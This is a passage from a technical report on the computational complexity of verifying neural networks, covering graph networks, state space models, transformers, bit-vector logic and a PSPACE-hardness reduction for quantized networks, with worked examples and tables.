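| State space model (diagonal) | PSPACE-complete | an exponentially long sequence |
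| Transformer with masked hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | a doubly exponentially long sequence |

EXPSPACE is like PSPACE but allows an exponential amount of memory.

#### Graph networks

A graph neural network attaches a vector to every vertex of a graph. For each vertex, a layer adds up the vectors of the vertex's successors (the vertices its edges point to) and passes this sum and the vertex's own vector through a small feedforward network. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a network that detects bots in a social network. One might want to prove that it flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute, whatever the surrounding graph looks like.

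After L layers, the output at a vertex depends only on vertices at most L steps away, which unfold into a tree. With two successors per vertex and 30 layers, the tree can have 2³¹ − 1 vertices, or about two billion. Guessing the whole tree at once would take exponential time, but a program can guess it one branch at a time, check that the values along each branch are consistent, and reuse the memory for the next branch. This takes only polynomial space. Savitch's theorem, which replaces guessing with systematic search while at most squaring the memory, then puts the problem in PSPACE.

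The proof of PSPACE-hardness starts from modal logic, whose formulas describe a vertex through its successors, as in "some successor has property p". Nested statements can imitate a quantified Boolean formula, with two successors standing for the two values of a "for all" variable. Sälzer and colleagues turn each modal formula into a graph network whose vectors contain only 0s and 1s. They assume that the width is given in unary, but three bits are enough for the hardness proof. If the number of layers has a fixed limit and the number of successors has a limit given in unary, the tree of successors has polynomial size. Guess-and-evaluate then works again, so the problem of proving a property is in coNP.

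Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, study graph networks with a global readout, in which each layer also uses the sum of the vectors of all vertices in the graph. They assume that the width is written in unary and that sums saturate, staying at the largest value when they would exceed it. Deciding whether some graph meets the conditions is then NEXPTIME-complete, so verifying that none does is coNEXPTIME-complete. Because NP and NEXPTIME are known to be different, these networks are provably harder to verify than feedforward ones.

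The readout rules out the search by branches, because the value at each vertex depends on the entire graph. It also lets a network count vertices. The hardness proof uses this to force the graph into a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid that wraps around at the edges, where coloured tiles must match their neighbours. Finding such a tiling is NEXPTIME-hard. Counting the grid's positions takes at least 2n bits, so the width in this proof has to grow with the instance, whereas three bits suffice without a readout.

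To prove the upper bound, Chernobrovkin and colleagues sort the vertices into kinds by the values of all the expressions the network computes there. There are at most exponentially many kinds, and constraints on the number of vertices of each kind can replace the graph. This requires a fixed order of addition, because the result of a saturating sum depends on the order. If 3 is the largest representable number, (3 + 3) − 3 gives 0 but 3 + (3 − 3) gives 3.

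Running a network with a readout is not much harder than running one without it, so the extra difficulty comes from having to consider every possible graph. If the number of vertices has a limit written in unary, the existence problem is NP-complete again. It is still hard in practice. In a prototype by Chernobrovkin and colleagues, even going from one vertex to two dramatically increased verification time.

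#### State space models and transformers

A state space model reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state of fixed size. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B values, so in a longer sequence some state must occur twice, and removing the symbols between the two occurrences doesn't change the final output. A program can therefore guess the sequence symbol by symbol while remembering only the current state and a step counter. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use this to show that the problem is in PSPACE when the width is constant or in unary. They also prove PSPACE-hardness for diagonal models, in which the current symbol can affect how much of each state entry carries over. For models that update the state with the same matrix at every step, they prove only NP-hardness, which leaves a gap between the lower bound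 and the PSPACE upper bound.

Transformers can refer back to any earlier part of the sequence through attention, so a program verifying one cannot forget what it has read. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* whether a transformer accepts any input. This is undecidable for a common theoretical model with unlimited precision. The problem is in NEXPTIME if the transformer's numbers have a fixed width and its position information repeats periodically, where both the width and the period count towards the instance size. Numbers of limited width can represent only so many cases, so any accepted sequence of more than exponential length can be shortened and still be accepted. The proof of NEXPTIME-hardness needs more general position information, so it does not match the upper bound exactly.

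*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves EXPSPACE-completeness for a different kind of transformer, even with a constant number of bits per value. In this model, each position copies information from the single position with the highest attention score, and a mask can restrict the choice to earlier positions. The NEXPTIME bound does not apply, because the mask provides non-periodic information about order.

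The proof makes the transformer check a counter. An accepted sequence has to look like 0000a#0001b#0010c#…, where every binary number is one larger than the last. The transformer can check this by attending only to the most recent # before each position. With N binary digits, the sequence must contain a row of 2^N symbols before the counter runs out and starts again for the next row. By attending to the previous occurrence of the same number, the transformer can compare each symbol with the one above it. The rows can then record each step of a machine with exponentially many memory cells. If that machine counts through all the values its memory can hold, the shortest accepted sequence has length at least 2^(2^N). This hardness proof does not cover the softmax attention of ordinary transformers, which averages over many positions.

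Deployed language models limit the length of their input. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that if the instance includes such a limit in unary, guess-and-evaluate applies and the problem is NP-complete, even for the encoders whose problem is undecidable without a limit. If the limit is in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

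## How writing the bit-width in binary makes bit-vector logic harder

Guess-and-evaluate fails when the width is a separate binary number, because a single value can then be too long to write down in polynomial time. The same difficulty arises without networks, when deciding whether a formula in bit-vector logic is satisfiable. This logic extends the language of bit-vector specifications with operations such as shifts and addition.

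### A million bits in seven digits

Jonáš and Strejček (2016) note in *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* that SMT-LIB, the input format of most solvers for such formulas, writes widths as decimal numbers. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes seven digits to write, and adding a zero to the end makes the variable ten times as wide. Solvers usually remove this compactness early by bit-blasting, which translates the formula into a circuit with a separate wire for every bit, and then into clauses. The same translation works for networks of fixed width.

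Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2015), in *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, show what this can cost. Their example declares three variables of a million bits each and requires

z = x + y, z = x << 1 and x ≠ y,

where x << 1 moves every bit of x one place to the left and fills the gap with 0. This shift doubles x, so x + y equals x + x and y has to equal x, which the last condition forbids. The file with this formula is 217 bytes long. The solver Boolector turned it into a circuit of 129 MB, and the list of clauses took up 843 MB. Raising the width to 10 million bits adds only four characters to the file, but their tools could then no longer translate it at all.

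A person can refute this formula in one line, so the example shows only that bit-blasting is a bad way to solve it, not that the problem itself is hard. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere proved in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* (2012) that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete with binary widths and the usual operations. The upper bound is the easier part to prove. Rewriting all widths in unary makes a formula at most exponentially longer, and with unary widths the problem is in NP because the bit-blasted circuit has polynomial size. Some earlier papers called the logic NP-complete without mentioning the encoding, but that is true only for unary widths.

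Writing the widths in binary doesn't make the problem harder if they grow at most polynomially with the number of variables and constants. Kovásznai and colleagues checked this condition for some SMT-LIB benchmarks. One family, about detecting overflow when multiplying two b-bit numbers, uses 2(b − 2) variables, so a larger width always comes with a longer formula. Another computes the upper half of a product with the same number of variables for every b, so the width can grow while the formula stays almost the same length.

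### How far apart can two bits influence each other?

The NEXPTIME result covers formulas with all the usual operations, but most of the difficulty comes from shifts. Fröhlich and colleagues kept the bitwise operations and equality and varied only which shifts were allowed.

| Operations allowed | Bits that can interact directly | Complexity with binary widths |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise operations and equality | Bits in the same position | NP-complete |
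| The same, plus shift by one place | Neighbouring bits | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, plus shift by any constant | Bits any distance apart | NEXPTIME-complete |

A bitwise AND computes each bit of its result from the two bits in the same position, so the bits in position 5 don't affect position 6 of the result. A shift by one lets each bit affect its neighbour. Shifting by 500,000 places this way takes 500,000 repetitions, but a formula that allows shifts by any constant needs only one shift, with the distance written in six digits.

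### Without shifts, a few positions are enough

A formula might require three variables x, y and z, each a million bits long, to differ from one another. Any solution has a position where x and y differ, one where x and z differ and one where y and z differ. Deleting all other positions leaves strings of at most three bits that still differ from one another.

The same method works for any formula in this fragment. Given a solution, we keep one position where the two sides differ for each false equality, and delete the other positions. True equalities stay true whichever positions we delete. Every equality therefore keeps its truth value, and so does the formula. Conversely, we can extend a short solution to the full width by repeating each vector's leftmost bit, because copying an existing position cannot change whether an equality holds.

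A formula with k equalities needs at most k bit positions, so a short certificate exists even if the declared width is very large. Constants complicate this because a condition such as x = 5 fixes the bits at particular positions. If the largest constant has d binary digits, Fröhlich and colleagues first turn the lowest d positions into separate one-bit variables. These digits are part of the formula, so d is at most the formula's length, and every constant is 0 in all higher positions.

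Henzinger and colleagues use exactly this fragment as their specification language, so it is in NP as long as no network is attached.

### With shift by one, a circuit can read the bits in order

Deleting positions no longer works when formulas can shift by one, because each bit may then depend on its neighbor. A program can still check a solution without storing it, by reading one bit of every variable at a time, from right to left. To check z = x << 1, it only has to keep track of the previous bit of x and whether it has found a mismatch.

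Kovásznai and colleagues turn this into a sequential circuit, a circuit that works in steps and keeps a few bits of memory between them. A counter stops it when it has read as many positions as the width prescribes. For the million-bit formula above, the memory could consist of

- one bit for the carry in x + y,
- one bit for the previous bit of x,
- three bits that record how each of the three conditions has fared so far, and
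- 20 bits for the counter.

That makes 25 bits, compared with a circuit of 129 MB. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some stream of input bits makes the circuit accept. This problem is in PSPACE by the same argument as for state space models.

This also helps in practice. On formulas with shifts by one, model checkers that explore such a circuit's states with decision diagrams beat ordinary bit-vector solvers by orders of magnitude on almost all benchmarks as the width grew. Model checkers that write out all the steps at once did no better than the ordinary solvers, since unrolling a million steps amounts to bit-blasting.

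To shift by c places, the circuit would have to store the last c bits it has read. That can be exponentially more than the number of digits in c, so the argument fails for arbitrary shifts. For the full logic, Kovásznai and colleagues report that translating formulas into another NEXPTIME-complete logic made a few faster to solve, but ordinary solvers were orders of magnitude faster on most.

### A whole truth table in one vector

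To prove that long shifts make the problem NEXPTIME-hard, Kovásznai and colleagues start from satisfiability with explicit dependencies. A formula with n "for all" variables has 2ⁿ cases. A vector of 2ⁿ bits has one position for each case, and its width takes only about n binary digits to write. For example, thirty variables need vectors of 1,073,741,824 bits, a width that takes only ten decimal digits to write.

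Each "for all" variable becomes a fixed vector, or mask, that gives its value in every case. For three variables u₁, u₂ and u₃, the masks have eight bits:

| Position | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns, read from top to bottom, are 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, so every combination of truth values occurs exactly once.

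Writing out the masks would take exponential space, but one short equation defines each of them. For U₂ it is

U₂ << 2 = NOT U₂.

The shift puts 0s in the two rightmost positions, so U₂ must have 1s there. Each further pair of bits must be the opposite of the pair to its right, which gives 00110011. The same equation gives U₁ with a shift of 1 and U₃ with a shift of 4.

An existential variable e becomes a vector E whose bits the solver may choose. Each bit is the value of e in one of the 2ⁿ cases, so E is the complete truth table for e. The Boolean formula's "and", "or" and "not" become bitwise operations on the vectors. A single equation then states that every bit of the result is 1, which means the formula holds in all 2ⁿ cases.

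### Shifts express what a choice may depend on

So far, every existential variable may depend on all the "for all" variables, because the bits of E are independent of one another. To stop e from depending on u₂, we have to require that its value stays the same whenever only u₂ changes. In the masks, changing u₂ means moving two positions. The 2012 proof therefore adds the condition

E AND U₂ = (E >> 2) AND U₂,

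where E >> 2 moves the bits two places to the right and fills the gap with 0s. It forces each bit of E in a position where u₂ is true to equal the bit two places to its left, where u₂ is false and everything else is unchanged.

Two "for all" variables are enough to see the effect. Suppose again that e₁ may depend only on u₁, e₂ may depend only on u₂, and they must differ exactly when u₁ and u₂ are both true. The vectors have four bits, and the conditions leave two free bits in each truth table:

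| Position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E₁ | a | b | a | b |
| E₂ | c | c | d | d |
| Must E₁ and E₂ differ? | no | no | no | yes |

The first three columns require a = c, b = c and a = d, so all four bits are equal. The last column requires b and d to differ, so there is no solution. If e₂ may depend on both variables, we drop the condition on E₂, and E₁ = 0000 with E₂ = 0001 is a solution.

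For n variables, the shifts go up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ places, half the length of the vector, but writing that distance in binary takes only n digits. The whole translation lengthens the formula at most cubically, so it is a valid reduction, and bit-vector logic with arbitrary shifts is therefore NEXPTIME-hard.

Ordinary quantified formulas need only shifts by one, because the order of the quantifiers restricts what each variable can depend on. Consider a formula that begins "there exists x, for all u₃ there exists y, for all u₂ and u₁ there exists z". The truth table for x must have the form aaaaaaaa, the one for y must have the form aaaabbbb, and the one for z is unrestricted. Comparing neighbouring bits is enough to enforce the first two forms, with y allowed to change only where U₃ changes. A variable that depends on u₁ and u₂ but not on u₃ would have the form abcdabcd. No quantifier order allows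 both this variable and y, and enforcing the form directly means comparing bits four places apart.

Fröhlich and colleagues also define the masks themselves using only shifts by one. From left to right, the columns of the 8-bit table count from 0 to 7, and adding 1 to a binary number flips a digit exactly when all lower digits are 1. For U₃ this gives

U₃ << 1 = U₃ XOR (U₁ AND U₂),

where XOR gives 1 wherever its two inputs differ. Each mask has a similar equation, which completes the proof that the logic with shifts by one is PSPACE-hard.

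### Addition is like a short shift, multiplication like a long one

Addition is in the same group as shift by one, because a carry moves one place at a time. Each operation can be expressed with the other, since x << 1 equals x + x, and addition can be written with bitwise operations, a helper vector that holds the carries, and a shift that moves them to the next position. Kovásznai and colleagues show that the problem also stays in PSPACE when subtraction, comparisons and multiplication by a constant are allowed.

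Allowing multiplication of two variables makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete. Multiplying x by 2^c shifts it by c places, and a short formula can build very large powers of two by repeated squaring. Starting from 2, twenty squarings give 2^1,048,576, which shifts x by more than a million places. If the factor must be a constant, the formula has to contain all of its digits, and 2^1,048,576 has over a million binary digits. Cutting a substring out of a vector and joining two vectors are also as powerful as arbitrary shifts.

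Deciding whether a formula that quantifies over bit-vectors is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete when widths are written in unary. For binary widths, Jonáš and Strejček proved that the problem is complete for AEXP(poly), the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there exists" and "for all". This class lies between NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE. Their proof again stores truth tables in vectors. For example, a function of three Boolean arguments becomes an 8-bit vector, and the arguments, read as a binary number, give the position of the result.

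These results hold for shifts in either direction. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that negating the masks turns the right shifts of the 2012 proof into left shifts. When a quantized layer rescales a non-negative sum s to ⌊s / 2^k⌋, it performs a logical right shift by k places, the same operation that the 2012 proof uses to restrict dependencies. Henzinger and colleagues use this correspondence by building networks that output the masks.

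## The reduction that proves PSPACE-hardness

Henzinger and colleagues prove that reachability is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks with bit-vector specifications if the instance gives the width in binary, even with no condition on the input. They translate a quantified Boolean formula into a network and an output condition, so that some input meets the condition exactly when the formula is true. Proving that no input meets it is also PSPACE-hard.

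Henzinger and colleagues only sketch the proof in their conference paper. The appendix of their technical report contains the full proof, with a few easily corrected misprints.

### One bit position for each case

From here on, k is the number of "for all" variables in the formula, not the size of a bit-shift. These variables have 2^k combinations of values, and every neuron in the network holds 2^k bits, one for each combination. As in the hardness proof for bit-vector logic, each "for all" variable becomes a fixed mask and each existential variable becomes a truth table. In that proof, the bit-vector formula contained the necessary shifts, but the specification language here has no shifts, so the network has to perform them.

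The positions run from left to right, and the first "for all" variable changes fastest. For two such variables a and c, this gives

- a = 0101
- c = 0011

The first two positions cover both values of a while c is 0, and the last two cover them again while c is 1.

For any variable in the formula, let u be the number of "for all" variables that come before it. The first 2^u positions of the vector go through all combinations of values for those u variables, and each later block of 2^u positions repeats them in the same order. An existential variable may depend only on the "for all" variables before it, so its truth table has 2^u bits, and these bits repeat until they fill the vector.

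### The input has to supply the ones

Every mask starts from a vector of all ones, which represents the number 2^(2^k) − 1. The network can't produce this vector by itself, because a polynomial number of layers with weights and biases of polynomial length cannot build a number that large from small constants. One of the network's inputs therefore has to supply the vector, and the output condition checks that it does.

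Call this input x. The gadget outputs three values: x itself, x >> 1, and x >> (2^k − 1), which leaves only the leftmost bit. The output condition then requires

x >> (2^k − 1) = 1 and (x >> 1) AND x = x >> 1.

The first equation makes the leftmost bit 1. The second requires x to have a 1 wherever its shifted copy has one, so every 1 before the last position has another 1 directly to its right. Together they force all the bits to be 1. With four bits, 0111 fails the first equation. The vector 1101 satisfies the first but fails the second, because its shifted copy is 0110 and 0110 AND 1101 is 0100, not 0110.

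The appendix writes the second requirement as "NOT (x >> 1) OR x", which is a vector rather than a condition, but the equation above expresses the same thing. Henzinger and colleagues use this gadget because writing out 2^k ones as a constant would take exponential space. Kovásznai and colleagues write the same vector as NOT 0. The specification language also allows this, so the single condition x = NOT 0 could replace both equations.

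### Building a mask by shifting, subtracting and doubling

The mask of a "for all" variable repeats a block of 2^u zeros followed by 2^u ones. Its gadget builds the first block from the vector of ones:

1. Shift the ones by 2^u places, which puts 2^u zeros in front.
2. Separately, shift them by 2^(u+1) places.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.

The remaining 1 bits are those between the two shift distances. The rest of the gadget fills the vector by repeatedly adding a copy of the completed part, shifted by that part's length. Each addition doubles the completed part, and the j-th shifts the copy by 2^(u+j) places. The copies never overlap, so the additions produce no carries. The mask is complete after k − u − 1 doublings.

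For three "for all" variables, the vectors have eight bits:

| Step | First variable (u = 0) | Second variable (u = 1) | Third variable (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones shifted by 2^u | 01111111 | 00111111 | 00001111 |
| Ones shifted by 2^(u+1) | 00111111 | 00001111 | 00000000 |
| Difference | 01000000 | 00110000 | 00001111 |
| After one doubling | 01010000 | 00110011 | – |
| After two doublings | 01010101 | – | – |

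Each doubling takes two layers. A quantized neuron shifts its whole sum, so the original and the shifted copy need separate neurons, and a third neuron in the next layer adds them. Every weight in the gadget is 0 or 1 except the −1 in the subtraction, and every bias is 0.

The appendix misprints two shift amounts. It gives the second shift for the block as 2^(2u) instead of 2^(u+1), and the j-th doubling shift as u + j instead of 2^(u+j). With u = 0, the first misprint would make both shifts for the block 1, so the subtraction would leave only zeros. It is harmless for u = 1, where both expressions give 4. The second misprint is wrong for every doubling. If we correct only the first, the four-bit gadget for a computes 0100 + 0010 = 0110 instead of 0100 + 0001 = 0101. The surrounding text describes the intended blocks correctly, so the theorem is not in doubt.

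Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), repeats the proof with both misprints. But where the paper calls verifying quantized networks harder than verifying idealized ones, Lechner writes "potentially harder", since nobody has proved that NP and PSPACE differ.

### Copying a truth table from the input

The truth table of an existential variable has to be free, so it comes from another input, z. Only the first 2^u bits of z may carry information. To enforce this, the gadget shifts the vector of ones by 2^u places and outputs the result, h, together with z. The output condition then requires

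z = z AND NOT h.

NOT h has ones only in the first 2^u positions, so z must be 0 everywhere else. The gadget then copies this block by the same kind of doubling as before. The block is half as long as a mask's block for the same u, so the j-th doubling shifts by 2^(u+j−1) places, and there are k − u doublings.

Two extreme cases show how this handles dependencies. If an existential variable comes before all the "for all" variables, then u = 0 and its table is a single bit, which the gadget copies into every position, so the variable has the same value in every case. If it comes after all of them, then u = k and the shift removes every 1 bit from h, so the condition allows any z and there is nothing to copy.

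The 2012 proof for bit-vector logic leaves the whole vector free and adds an equation for each variable that the vector must not depend on. Here, a variable always depends on the first u "for all" variables, so repeating a block is enough.

### Checking every case with one equation

The last step replaces each variable in the quantifier-free part of the formula with the output of its gadget, and each "and", "or" and "not" with the corresponding bitwise operation. The result is again a vector of 2^k bits, each giving the truth value of the formula for one combination of values of the "for all" variables. The output condition requires this vector to equal x, the vector of ones, and also includes the conditions that check x and the truth tables.

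If the quantified formula is true, the existential variables have truth tables that together make it true. We get an input that meets the condition by writing each table at the start of its variable's z, filling the rest of z with zeros, and setting x to all ones. (The appendix sets the last input to 0 here, which is another slip.) Conversely, if an input meets the condition, the first 2^u bits of each existential variable's z give a truth table for that variable, and these tables make the formula true in all 2^k cases.

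Bits in different positions interact only in the network, through shifts, and bits of different existential variables interact only in the output condition.

### Two formulas with four-bit vectors

For example, the formula "for all a there is b such that for all c: a XOR b" has two "for all" variables, so all vectors have four bits. Only one "for all" variable, a, comes before b, so b's truth table has two bits, one for a = 0 and one for a = 1.

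The formula is true, because b can always be the opposite of a. The table for this choice is 10, so the input z is 1000. The network computes:

- **a:** 0111 − 0011 = 0100, and one doubling gives 0100 + 0001 = 0101.
- **b:** h is 0011, so NOT h is 1100 and z passes the check. One doubling gives 1000 + 0010 = 1010.
- **c:** 0011 − 0000 = 0011, with no doubling.

The condition compares a XOR b with the vector of ones. The specification language has no XOR, but "(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)" is equivalent.

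| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a XOR b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is 1111, so the condition holds.

Now consider "for all a there is b such that for all c: b XOR c". It is false, because b would have to be the opposite of c before the value of c is known. Its quantifiers are the same, so it leads to exactly the same network. Only the output condition changes. To get b XOR c = 1111, b would have to be 1100, but the gadget can output only vectors that repeat after two bits:

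| Input z | b after copying | b XOR c |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 | 0011 |
| 0100 | 0101 | 0110 |
| 1000 | 1010 | 1001 |
| 1100 | 1111 | 1100 |

None of the four allowed inputs gives 1111. Entering 1100 directly does not help, because the gadget adds its shifted copy, 0011, and turns it into 1111.

This formula also shows why the condition on z is necessary. Without it, the input 1010 would produce 1010 + 0010 = 1100, because the addition causes a carry. The false formula would then appear to be true. The condition rejects this input, since 1010 AND 1100 is 1000.

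If we move "there is b" to the end, the formula begins "for all a, for all c there is b". Now b can depend on both a and c, and the formula becomes true. In the network, h becomes 0000 and the gadget for b no longer copies anything. The input 1100 then gives b = 1100 and meets the condition.

### Why the instance stays small

The largest gadget belongs to an existential variable at the beginning of the formula. It needs k doublings of three neurons each, plus four neurons for z, its copy, x and h, which makes 3k + 4. The appendix gives a maximum of 2k + 4, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A formula with n variables needs n gadgets, plus the four neurons that check x. The gadgets have different depths, so in a strictly layered network some values must pass through neurons that only copy them. The deepest gadget has 2k + 1 layers after the input, so copying adds at most a few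 neurons per variable in each layer.

Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The only large numbers are the width, 2^k, and the shift amounts, which are at most 2^k, so each takes at most k + 1 binary digits. Henzinger and colleagues estimate the network's size to be on the order of n³. The output condition contains the original formula once, with a width of about k digits attached to each vector, and a few extra equations for each variable, so the condition's size is on the order of n times the length of the formula.

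For a formula with 40 universal and 40 existential variables, the gadgets have fewer than 10,000 neurons in total, not counting those that only pass values on. The bit-width, 2^40, takes only 41 binary digits to write, but storing the value of a single neuron takes 2^40 bits, or about 137 gigabytes.

If the width were written in unary, the instance would contain more than a trillion symbols. Constructing it would take exponential time, but a reduction must run in polynomial time. The same problem arises if the width is in binary but the shift amounts are in unary, because some shifts are by half the vector's width.

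### Short shifts are enough, and long shifts give more

Fröhlich and colleagues proved that bit-vector logic with shifts by one place is already PSPACE-hard, which gives a shorter proof of the theorem. The reduction uses a single-layer network that outputs each input v together with v >> 1. The output condition can then use v >> 1 wherever the formula shifts v by one place, the only operation the specification language lacked. This proof doesn't need gadgets with long shifts or copies of truth tables.

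This version also works when the definition of a quantized network has no separate shift amount. Alsmann and colleagues restate the theorem for networks with rational weights, where a shift by c places corresponds to a weight of 1/2^c. The denominator of such a weight has c + 1 binary digits, so the shift by 2^(k−1) places in the original proof would make the instance exponentially long. A shift by one place needs only the weight ½, a format with at least one fractional bit, and rounding down.

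In the model of Henzinger and colleagues, however, a layer can shift by any distance, and the distance takes few digits to write. This makes the problem harder than their theorem states. The 2012 proof uses equations that compare a truth table with a shifted copy of itself to restrict what the table may depend on. A network can output the table and the copy side by side, and the rest of each equation uses only bitwise operations. If we use such equations in place of the copying, we can translate formulas with explicit dependencies, whose satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. Verification is therefore NEXPTIME-hard if layers can shift by arbitrary distances written in binary. This matches the upper bound Henzinger and colleagues mention for their problem.

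### Linear inequalities through an extra neuron

The bit-vector language cannot add or compare numbers, yet most properties of interest are about which output is larger. Henzinger and colleagues solve this by moving the arithmetic into the network. For an inequality

a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ + b ≥ 0

they add an output neuron whose weights are a₁, …, aₘ and whose bias is b. For a network with N-bit values, the neuron shifts its sum by N − 1 places, which is meant to leave only the sign bit. This bit is 0 for non-negative numbers and 1 for negative ones, so the inequality becomes the condition that the extra output is 0.

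This construction does not quite fit the paper's definition of a layer. The bit-shift rounds a small negative sum down to −1, and the clamp then raises it to 0, the same output as for a small positive sum. The construction works only if the shift operates on the sum as a string of N bits and fills the vacated positions with zeros. A simple repair is to negate all the weights and the bias and omit the shift. The clamp then outputs 0 exactly when the original sum is at least 0.

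For N = 8 and a sum s, the three versions give:

| s | Shift by 7, then clamp | Shift the 8-bit string by 7 | Negate s, then clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With one extra neuron per inequality, the output condition can combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The robustness check for the handwritten 3 now takes one reachability problem instead of the nine it took with linear specifications. Nine extra neurons compare the other digits' scores with the score for 3, and the output condition requires at least one of these neurons to output 0.

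Checking properties like this one only requires comparing each extra output with 0. The hardness proof also applies AND, OR and NOT to entire vectors, which lets it check 2^k cases with one equation. Henzinger and colleagues concede that their logic is "strictly more expressive than what we need" for Boolean combinations of linear inequalities, which they call the most common form of specification in practice.

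## Upper bounds, and what the hardness result does and does not cover

Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard and gave an easy upper bound of NEXPTIME. When the bit width is written in binary, an input is at most exponentially longer than the instance, so a nondeterministic program can guess an input and run the network on it in exponential time. They left open where the problem lies between the two classes.

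In May 2026, Alsmann and colleagues reported that verification is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers. Their proof works for weights with short binary expansions, such as 3/4, but not for every rational weight. It also doesn't apply to the 2021 definition of a network, in which a layer can shift by any distance.

### Five problems and their reported complexity

Alsmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of network. A rational network is what this report calls an idealized network. A quantized network has weights that already fit the number format it computes with. A dynamically quantized network consists of exact rational weights and a separate format, and the weights are rounded to that format before the network runs. For fixed-point numbers, the format is two numbers, written in binary, that give the number of integer bits and the number of fractional bits.

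Rational networks only go with linear specifications, since a real number has no fixed number of bits. The other two kinds go with either specification language, so there are five problems. The answers for dynamically quantized networks can also depend on the format:

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | – |
| Quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
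| Dynamically quantized, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The width is written in binary only in the last three rows. Alsmann and colleagues conclude from the middle column that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over those for real-valued networks, if the specification is linear.

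### An automaton that reads all the numbers at once

An exponentially long input does not fit into polynomial memory, so a PSPACE algorithm has to process it piece by piece. Alsmann and colleagues do this with a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and stores only its current state, one of finitely many. Their automaton reads all inputs and outputs of the network in parallel, starting with the rightmost bit of each. It accepts exactly when the outputs are those the network computes from the inputs.

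For a neuron that computes y = 3x, the automaton works like multiplication on paper. With x = 7 (00111) and y = 21 (10101), it goes through five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit of x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry from the previous step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 × bit + carry | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Required bit of y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry to the next step | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

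The carry never exceeds 2, however long x is. For a neuron with several inputs and integer weights, the limit is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 100 inputs and weights between -127 and 127, the carry is at most 12,700 and fits into 15 bits including its sign, regardless of how many bits the network uses.

The rest of the layer depends on information that is not available when the automaton needs it, so it guesses and checks later:

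- **ReLU:** Whether a neuron is active depends on the sign of its sum, and the sign bit comes last. The automaton guesses the activation pattern at the start and compares it with the signs at the end.
- **Rounding:** The automaton guesses whether rounding adds 1 in the last place. It collects the part that rounding discards and rejects if the guess turns out to be wrong.
- **Overflow:** If the carry into the sign bit differs from the carry out of it, the sum has overflowed. The output then has to be the largest or smallest representable number.

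A state therefore consists of a position counter, the carries, the guesses and the discarded fractions. For 100 neurons of the size above, the carries alone take up 1,500 bits, so there can be more than 2^1,500 states. That is too many to list, but two short programs can describe the automaton instead. One decides whether the automaton can move from one given state to another on a given symbol, and the other decides whether a given state is accepting. Alsmann and colleagues call an automaton in this form succinct.

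A second succinct automaton checks the bit-vector specification. It needs only a counter and one flag per equation. The flag records whether the two sides have differed so far. Running both automata side by side gives an automaton that accepts exactly the counterexamples. As with state space models, a program can check in polynomial space whether this combined automaton accepts any string, by guessing the string one symbol at a time.

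The method comes from earlier work on idealized networks. In *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022) built automata that read real numbers as infinite strings, starting with the sign. These automata must handle numbers that have two binary expansions, such as 12, which is both 1100.000… and 1011.111….

Sälzer and colleagues construct the whole automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the network. Checking whether it accepts anything then takes time linear in its number of states. A construction that always produced a small automaton in polynomial time would therefore solve the NP-complete reachability problem in polynomial time, so the blow-up is unavoidable unless P equals NP. The succinct version avoids storing the full automaton, which saves memory but not necessarily time.

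### Floating-point numbers have to be aligned

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. To add two such numbers, we first have to shift the mantissa of the smaller number right by the difference between the exponents. If the exponents are 0 and 1,000, the mantissa shifts by 1,000 places. An automaton that reads the digits in order has to store all the digits in between.

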